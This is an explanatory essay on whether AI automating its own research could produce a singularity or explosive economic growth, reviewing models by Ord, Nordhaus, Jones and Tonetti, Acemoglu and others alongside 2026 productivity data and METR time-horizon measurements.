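The time research takes affects the mathematics of the singularity as well as its date. The equation A' = kA^r treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps produce the next one. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a better AI system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

The table compares two imaginary sequences of AI systems. In one, every generation takes six months. The first generation is twice as able as its predecessor, the second is four times as able as the first, the third is eight times as able as the second, and so on. In the other, each generation adds only one unit of ability. The first generation also takes six months, but each later one takes half as long as the one before.

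| Generation | Month (fixed generation time) | Ability | Month (halving generation time) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 64 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,024 | 11.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 60 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 11.99 | 11 |

The second sequence has a singularity at 12 months, because infinitely many generations fit into that time. The first grows faster than any exponential but never has a singularity, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

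Ord proves that a singularity in this kind of model requires both that generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and that the improvements add up to an unlimited total. If the nth generation takes 6/n months, for example, generation times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The first million generations would take about seven years, but there would be no date by which infinitely many had happened.

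Generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (inventing a new way to make chips), months (improving the main training run) and seconds (rewriting the instructions and tools around a model). The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains would soon run out if the rest stayed the same. The default is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but always finite, which looks like an unusual case in the continuous equations.

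Chan and colleagues report that major training runs can take three months or more. Their tenfold acceleration would mean doubling software efficiency about every two weeks, so if each generation took three months, it would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, which takes less time than the run itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so AI might keep making them shorter. But a company would have to choose whether to use an efficiency gain to finish sooner or to train a better model.

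In a path Ord considers particularly plausible, growth would become faster than exponential as AI takes over research and generation times fall from human timescales towards machine timescales. Once they can't fall any further, growth would settle into a much faster exponential. It would later level off as the systems approach some limit on what software can do, which could be well below the limits of intelligence.

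This makes a mathematical singularity much less likely, but AI progress could still be fast. If each generation eventually took one month and doubled efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient every year. Ord also warns that estimates of the returns over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the returns and the generation time change later.

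### Can self-improvement be sustained?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against the singularity in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude, and that such a strong claim needs very strong evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites Thorstad for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

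Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the growth to fade. Good ideas become harder to find. A process with many parts can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part. Hardware will run into physical limits. And exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in what programs can do.

Even if ideas get harder to find, AI research could still speed itself up. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they improved five times as fast as research effort grew. If those chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated. Diminishing returns slow this feedback loop, but whether they stop it depends on how much the loop adds to the research workforce.

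Whether improvement looks linear can also depend on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. Ord shows that if either a measure of ability or its logarithm reaches infinity, the other does so on the same date. A linear trend on one scale therefore doesn't rule out a singularity. The trend still matters in practice, because a system whose useful abilities rise only with the logarithm of its efficiency might change the world much less than one would expect from its efficiency.

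Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer, and many people who expect rapid progress accept them. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-curve, with obstacles slowing it long before any singularity. They also think nobody can rule out further acceleration over the next few years, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research and it is unclear when the obstacles will become serious.

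The disagreement is then about how long the acceleration could last, which depends heavily on λ and β. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently improved threefold to sixfold a year. At that pace, the 370-fold improvement in Chan and colleagues' example equals only three to five years of ordinary progress, so the acceleration could be dramatic without lasting very long. If λ is 0.5, the 15 million-fold improvement equals 9 to 15 years at the same pace, and Thorstad's doubts about whether the gains can continue become much more serious.

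## Could the tasks and materials AI cannot replace hold growth down?

Even if AI research speeds itself up, better software still has to raise the output of an economy that also depends on care work, construction, land and energy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve.

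### Nordhaus's model

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing for each worker, so spending on computing rises relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 5% more, so spending on computing falls relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1, the ratio of computing spending to wages stays the same.

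Nordhaus built a growth model around this number. Output comes from two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Each unit of information capital becomes more productive at a constant rate h, and the economy invests a fixed share of its output in more of it. The growth rate of output is then

g = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n

where g_K is the growth rate of the stock of information capital, n is the growth rate of the workforce, and α is capital's share of income. The elasticity determines what happens to α.

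- With an elasticity above 1, α tends to one. The economy becomes information capital producing more information capital, each unit more productive than the last, and growth keeps rising.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, α is constant and growth settles at αh/(1 − α) + n. If α is a third, h is 10% and the workforce is constant, that is 5% a year.
- With an elasticity below 1, α tends to zero and growth falls to n. Computing can go on getting cheaper forever, but it stops mattering to the economy.

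Nordhaus simulated the first case with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages are also growing by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income approaches zero.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. This happens because spending shifts towards the input that improves fastest. The model doesn't produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, despite Nordhaus's title. Once capital does nearly everything, its growth rate is proportional to its productivity, which rises 10% a year, so growth is double exponential rather than hyperbolic.

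The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon believed in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet expected only "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks the first belief makes the second unlikely. A computer that can do anything a worker can is a very good substitute for one, which implies a high elasticity of substitution between computers and workers. The argument for slow growth is strongest while computers can do only some jobs.

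### Two tasks, one of them a thousand times faster

Suppose a product takes two tasks to make, and a worker spends four hours a day on each to make one unit. A new machine makes the first task a thousand times faster, which cuts it from four hours to about 14 seconds. The worker can now spend almost the whole day on the second task, and output rises from 1 unit a day to 1.998. Making the first task infinitely fast would add only another 0.002 units a day.

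Even this small gain depends on the worker being able to switch to the second task. If each task had its own specialist and nobody else could help with the second, output would not rise.

The example assumes that the product always needs the two tasks in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero). The table shows what happens if the maker can replace some of the expensive task with the cheap one. Each task starts with half the working time, and workers can move freely between them.

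| Elasticity between the tasks | Output with one task 1,000 times faster | Output with one task infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 500 | No limit |

Economists call the slow task a weak link. In 1993, Kremer named a theory of weak links after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

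### The cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so a larger share of spending goes to services that improve slowly. Overall growth then depends more and more on the slow sectors, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

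Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine it with automation. In their model, production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. People do each task until a machine can, and every year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more of the work, but as machines become plentiful, the things they make get cheaper, which lowers that share.

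In the paper's main example, automation and the fall in prices balance each other. Output grows at a steady rate, capital's share of income levels off at about a third, and workers keep the other two-thirds even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero. So a century of steady growth is compatible with a great deal of automation, and near-complete automation need not make growth accelerate. But the result depends on the assumed pace of automation, and Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough to predict whether automation would outpace the fall in prices.

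Research has weak links as well. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. If the machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% multiplied by their share of the budget. Suppose machines take a fifth of the budget and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5. Machines that are 10% better then speed up progress by about 2%, and infinitely good machines speed it up by only 56%. Larger gains require AI to take over more of the tasks. If AI did 90% of the tasks infinitely well, rather than at the same cost as people, progress would be 100 times as fast.

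A discovery must also get through the rest of the economy before it raises output, so Benjamin Jones writes of a double bottleneck.

### How much do weak links slow growth?

The most detailed estimates come from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which is still a preliminary draft. They begin with an extreme question: how much would output rise if AI did some group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed? For a group that accounts for a share s of output, with an elasticity σ between tasks, output is multiplied by

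(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, so infinite free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, they put the gain at 18% with σ at 0.3. The formula gives 19%, the same figure that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes from a later essay by Charles Jones.

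That 19% is low partly because holding everything else fixed keeps workers in their current jobs. In the two-task example, it corresponds to the specialists who can't switch. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining jobs and was as productive there as the people already doing them, the same equations would give a gain of 48%. If the stock of buildings and machines later grew in proportion to output, output would end up about 2.7 times as high. The transfer would be slow and many people would be worse at their new jobs, so the actual gain might be well below this. Still, 19% is closer to AI's immediate effect than to its effect after twenty years.

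Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast machines took over tasks over longer periods. They asked a version of ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in each year. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

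They rightly call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half the chatbot's figure, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1. The finding that automation caused much of past growth is plausible on other grounds, but the forecasts that follow rely on very uncertain numbers.

In those forecasts, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the historical pattern, the acceleration is barely visible. Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides from a talk by Charles Jones in May 2026 have slightly higher figures, with growth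 of 13% in 2040, which is still below the usual thresholds for explosive growth.

In this model, growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the slower version of the model, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell them apart using data from the next few decades.

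### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has made the best-known low forecast. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses Hulten's theorem, by which the productivity gain equals the fraction of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. According to MIT Sloan, he estimates that AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* gives the resulting productivity gain as about 0.06% a year, or 0.6% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 12% on the affected tasks. In the version that MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes, output rises somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

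The method is sound for small changes, but both inputs could easily be too low. Acemoglu made the estimate in 2024, before AI systems could do a day's software work unaided. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his figure. If AI could do 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a 20% gain, or a little under 2% a year for a decade.

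That would roughly double American growth per person, which is still far from explosive. The theorem can't produce an explosion because it counts only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out AI systems that make discoveries and the possibility of using output to expand the workforce. Acemoglu's forecast therefore assumes that neither will matter within ten years, and it gives no reason to think they won't matter later.

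### How fast would automation have to be?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. Economists assume that many tasks will need people for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

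Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On this view, AI systems now learn generally enough that robots mostly need more data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040. This is a disagreement about robots rather than economics, and Bayesian Investor says the same model should produce the faster growth if given the earlier dates. Given the state of robots today, 2030 looks early. But the slower forecast predicts long delays because it extrapolates from past automation, which involved almost no machines that could learn a wide range of jobs.

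Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The equations in Jones and Tonetti make it possible to put a number on "fast enough". When machines take over some of people's tasks, people concentrate on the rest. If the set of tasks that need people shrinks at a rate x, and capital keeps pace, output per person grows at about

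x / (1 − σ)

With σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires the set to shrink by about 17% a year, halving roughly every four years. Between 1950 and 2023 it shrank by 1.7% a year, a rate that halves it every 40 years. Automation would therefore have to be about ten times faster than in the past.

Tadepalli estimated an even faster pace for AI research, with each doubling of AI's time horizon automating 60% of the remaining tasks. But people do those tasks at a computer, where AI is strongest. Slower sectors would set the pace for the economy as a whole, and nobody has measured how fast general-purpose robots will improve at wiring or nursing.

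A few tasks that never pass to machines would not rule out explosive growth either, because they limit how large the economy can become rather than how fast it gets there. Suppose machines did 95% of the work people do now at almost no cost. If everybody moved to the other 5%, each of those tasks would get 20 times as much labour. With σ at 0.3 and enough capital, output would eventually be about 72 times as high. Growing that much would take 16 years at 30% a year. Even with fixed proportions, the economy could grow 20-fold, which would take 11 years at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu make the related argument that rapid automation could cause a large but possibly temporary surge in growth.

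### Electricity, chips and construction

If machines could do all the work, the weak links would be physical inputs rather than people. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them and argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering. That goes too far, since an economy with plenty of robots and too little electricity still has a weak link. But a shortage of electricity is easier to fix than a shortage of workers, because robots can build power stations, while no amount of investment quickly produces more people.

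Electricity already limits how fast companies can install AI chips. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency projects that this will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities will account for about three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that slow grid connections limit data centre growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support.

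Three-quarters of the projected increase is about 386 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts running continuously. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, that would power about 40 million more H100 equivalents. Chip makers sold nearly 30 million in 2026 alone, if sales kept to their trend. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, and companies may find more power than the agency expects, for instance by building their own generators. But unless chips become much more efficient or companies find much more power, the stock of computing power can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030.

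These shortages are mostly delays. The world isn't running out of electricity or silicon, and a grid connection that takes five years still gets built. But delays that recur in every round of investment reduce the growth rate, because new machines can't help build the next ones until they are installed.

Erdil and Besiroglu tested this by letting investment take effect gradually, and concluded that delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly. The loss may be larger than that suggests. If g₀ is the growth rate without delays and T is the average delay in years, their set-up implies that the actual growth rate g satisfies

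g(1 + gT) = g₀

With an average delay of two years, growth of 30% a year falls to 21%, and growth of 100% falls to 50%, so delays matter more the faster the economy would otherwise grow. Growth of 21% is still about seven times today's rate, so construction times are a better argument against a singularity than against explosive growth.

Robots that build robots face the same kind of limit. To double, the robot economy has to copy the robots and everything they depend on, including mines, factories and power stations. If making a second set of all this takes two years, growth can't exceed about 41% a year, and if it takes ten years, the limit is about 7%. The time to copy the slowest essential part, which might be a chip factory, matters much more than the time to assemble a robot.

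### Land and raw materials

Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Even if land and minerals took a tenth of all income, the economy would easily meet Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for hyperbolic growth.

However, that condition assumes an elasticity of 1. With a lower elasticity, land would take a growing share of income as everything else became plentiful, and it would eventually hold back the whole economy. If land's share starts at a tenth and the elasticity is 0.5, no quantity of machines could raise output more than tenfold. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in about nine years. With an elasticity of 0.75, the limit would be a thousandfold increase, which would take 26 years at the same growth rate.

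Nobody knows the right elasticity for such large changes. Technology also raises the limit, as it did when better farming fed more people from the same fields. Land and materials are therefore a good reason to expect explosive growth to end, but on present evidence they don't help much in predicting when. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complain that people who argue from physical limits of any kind rarely show how much growth could happen before those limits are reached.

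### Regulation and the demand for human work

Governments could also slow growth by restricting the development or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously because strict enough rules could prevent explosive growth altogether. But they would probably have to be worldwide and long-lasting. Countries and companies would have strong incentives to break the rules, and enforcement would get harder as AI systems became cheaper to train.

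Ordinary procedures mostly cause delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A month makes little difference to growth over a decade, but a drug trial that must follow patients for five years is a more serious obstacle.

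People may also prefer that humans do some kinds of work, even if machines could do them. Charles Jones suggests the arts, music and sport as examples. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the weaker objections because it tends to underestimate AI that could replace people across a wide range of tasks.

Consumer demand for human services could still greatly reduce measured growth. Nordhaus applies the elasticity of substitution to consumers as well as firms, in a model economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machine output doubles every year while human services don't grow at all. If human services take half of all spending, measured growth is about 50% a year. If their share rises to 90%, it is about 10%. With an elasticity below 1, their share would keep rising, so measured growth could slow down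 even while machine output kept doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and find none decisive. They are least sure about how strictly governments will regulate AI, how quickly the economy can expand its land, energy and capital, and how fast automation will happen. They also don't know how much superhuman abilities would be worth. They put the odds of explosive growth by the end of this century at roughly even, so even if it happens, it could be decades away.

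## Are there signs of acceleration in AI research or the economy?

If growth were about to explode, some economic statistics should start to change first. In 2015 Nordhaus proposed seven tests for such changes in American data. Most of them come from the model in which information capital gradually replaces labour. Five of the seven were negative.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

One test concerns what consumers buy, and the other six concern how the economy produces things.

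1. Consumer spending. Growth rises if people spend a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for 89 kinds of consumption, with data going back to 1929. Products whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.
2. Productivity growth. This should rise as machines improve and do more of the work. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014.
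3. Capital's share of income. In the model this approaches 100%. It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so the test was positive.
4. The price of capital goods. Machines in general should get cheaper at an increasing rate as computers become a larger part of the total. Outside computing, prices were falling slowly.
5. Capital relative to output. The stock of machines, adjusted for quality, should grow faster and faster relative to output. The ratio had drifted down since 1960.
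6. Information capital's share of all capital. This should also approach 100%. It was rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, which made this the other positive test.
7. Wages. These accelerate in the model, even though workers' share of income shrinks. Actual wage growth was slowing.

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80%. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar level.

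Those dates depend on machines replacing labour at the same gradual pace as before. If AI became able to do most jobs within a decade, capital's share would probably rise much faster. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as growing income from housing. Nordhaus thought his figures probably overstated the increase.

The published version, Nordhaus (2021), still concludes that the singularity is not near, but it changes the list to six tests of production. Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital-goods prices and wages, and added tests of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and of productivity growth that official statistics miss.

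In theory, the elasticity matters most, because growth accelerates in the model only if the elasticity is above 1. Past estimates are close to 1, and the data are not enough to tell whether it is above or below 1. For information capital alone, most estimates were above 1, though the figure for computer equipment may have been lower since 2000.

The other new test responds to a common defence of the singularity, that digital technology has made people much richer in ways that output figures leave out. If computers have improved far more than official price indexes show, businesses that use them would produce more from what looks like the same equipment, and productivity would speed up outside the technology industry. Nordhaus found no general increase of this kind.

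Kurzweil makes a similar defence for free services. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, quotes his estimate that Facebook was worth $287 billion to its American users in 2020, if their time is valued at the minimum wage. That was about 1.4% of American output. Spread over the 16 years since Facebook started, it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Even several services of that size would not turn ordinary growth into explosive growth.

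### The scoreboard in 2026

American productivity growth has recovered to about its post-war average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in business outside farming has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%.

AI can't explain most of the improvement, because capable AI agents arrived only near the end of the period. The latest figures are better evidence about AI. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

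One quarter is a poor guide, though. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the same quarter, which the bureau raised to 4.9% about a month later. Annual rates magnify small changes because they show what would happen if a three-month change continued for a year.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2015 | Latest American data |
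|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Negative | No comparable update |
| Productivity growth | Negative | 2.4% over the past year, close to the post-war average |
| Capital's share of income | Positive | Up to 47.3% of business output, a record |
| Price of capital goods | Negative | No comparable update |
| Capital relative to output | Negative | No comparable update |
| Information capital's share | Positive | Rising for software and equipment |
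| Wages | Negative | Real hourly pay up 0.7% over the past year |

Capital's share of output, 47.3%, is everything that does not go to workers as pay. Pay accounts for the other 52.7%, its lowest share since the series began in 1947. If capital's share rose by 0.47 points a year, the pace Nordhaus projected, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, almost exactly when he said it would. To reach 80% by 2040, it would have to rise about five times as fast.

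The wage test is still negative, but slow wage growth is compatible with either ordinary growth or the start of rapid automation. Wages accelerate in Nordhaus's model because machines and people remain imperfect substitutes. In Hanson's model, machines replace people completely, and wages fall while output grows rapidly.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a more formal update that follows 12 indicators. Three come from Nordhaus's list, and the rest include interest rates, energy use and economic growth. The lab uses data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator normally fluctuates, then calculates how unusual its recent average would be if nothing had changed since 2010. The lab treats an average in the top 5% of simulated outcomes as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence.

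In July 2026 two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, including economic growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity. The lab found no decisive evidence of acceleration overall.

The two indicators with strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, were already rising long before modern AI. The lab compares their current levels with those in 2010 rather than with the levels they would have reached on their earlier trends, so it counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. This is a reasonable way to measure how far the economy has moved towards the singularity in Nordhaus's model, but it does not show that AI has sped anything up.

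The lab left out Nordhaus's ratio of capital to output because acceleration could either raise or lower it, so it would not be a very useful test. The ratio may rise at first, as companies accumulate a lot of machines that do not yet produce much. It would fall if growth later came from increasingly productive machines.

### Building data centres and using them

Investment in AI can raise economic growth before AI makes anyone more productive. If investment in AI chips and data centres had risen from $500 billion to its present level of almost $1 trillion in a single year, the increase alone would have added about 0.4 percentage points to world growth, even if nobody used the chips.

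This effect disappears when the spending stops rising. If companies spent a trillion dollars again the next year, they would add nothing to growth, because growth is the change in output. To add another 0.4 points to growth, they would have to spend about $1.5 trillion. The effect is also smaller in the United States than these figures imply, because statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, and most advanced chips come from abroad.

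Growth from using AI should instead appear as higher productivity in businesses that buy AI services, such as law firms, hospitals and shops, and it could continue after construction slows. Labour productivity is an imperfect way to detect it because a finished data centre, which has expensive machines and few employees, raises the country's average output per hour even if nobody else works any faster. Total factor productivity avoids this problem by subtracting the contribution of the machines, but official estimates arrive later and are less precise.

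Data from the third quarter of 2026 hint that more than construction was involved. Business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change, and a construction boom by itself would normally add hours. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, so the gains came from other industries. This pattern is consistent with AI helping with office work, but also with firms being slow to hire, as they often are when demand picks up.

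Investment data are even harder to interpret. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, information equipment now makes up as large a share of business equipment as it did in the early 2000s. The share was last this high around the dot-com boom, which ended in a crash without leading to explosive growth, so this indicator would have given a false alarm in 2000.

Electricity generation is also growing slightly faster than usual, though total energy use is not. Both measure what companies put into AI, not how valuable the results are.

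### How fast are AI systems improving?

The clearest signs of acceleration are in tests of AI itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

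Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives the doubling times for earlier periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend before 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate in November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

Doubling times keep shrinking on a hyperbolic curve, and those in the table have shrunk. But small errors could explain the difference between the last two rows, which would disappear if the 2025 figure were 10% too high and the 2026 figure 10% too low.

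*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, had already found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Growth may therefore have jumped from one exponential to a faster one and stayed there. The analysis attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing used for this training. METR's latest estimate shows no slowdown so far.

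A new training method, such as reinforcement learning, can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Another measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the new method. One would expect this pattern from reinforcement learning, whereas a general speed-up in research should eventually improve other abilities as well.

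Estimates of how fast METR's time horizon grows are more reliable than estimates of its length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, including cases where they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were included, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

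Forecasts based on single models have been unreliable in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, one new model was already estimated at 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she called her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

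A time horizon also leaves out much of what workers do. It allows for failure half the time, covers mostly software tasks, and gives little weight to deciding which problems are worth solving. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that many people still share the graph as if it showed how soon AI will replace knowledge workers.

METR's update also included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this weakness is directly relevant to whether AI could run a research programme by itself.

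### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

The increase in Claude's share of the work from 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, but it doesn't directly show how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% without taking up any of the researchers' time, and they spent all the time they saved on the other 74%, research would go about 35% faster. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce this figure, and Claude's help with the rest of the work would raise it. The speed-up would also be smaller if Claude's share grew partly because it took on extra tasks that nobody would have bothered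 with before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of AI research directly, with unusual access to the company. Newsroom America describes its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

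A doubling would give the company two years of progress in one, but it would not by itself mean that AI research had become self-sustaining. Progress would keep accelerating only if each new model increased the speed-up by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

If AI research everywhere had doubled in speed, algorithmic efficiency should eventually rise faster too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it rises threefold to sixfold a year, so at double speed it would rise ninefold to 36-fold. No such change has appeared in the estimates yet, but they look back over several years, while most of the increase in Claude's role came in the past year. The range is also so wide that a moderate acceleration could easily go undetected.

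Algorithmic efficiency also measures only how much less computing a company needs for the same result, so it misses abilities that no earlier system had. It includes gains that depend on training larger models. Steady sixfold growth is fast, but it is exponential, which means the growth rate is constant. Detecting acceleration would require measuring the growth rate over several periods, and the present data are too rough for that.

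### From code to products

In software development, large gains in activity can produce much smaller gains in useful output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

By those figures, programmers produced 2.8 times as much coding activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the products or gone into projects that are not finished yet. But people would presumably have downloaded more software if the products had become much better or more numerous in ways they cared about.

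This is the weak-link problem in a single industry. Writing code was only one step between an idea and a product people want. Somebody still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and persuade customers to try it. The near-tripling in the amount of code therefore overstates the growth in the industry's output.

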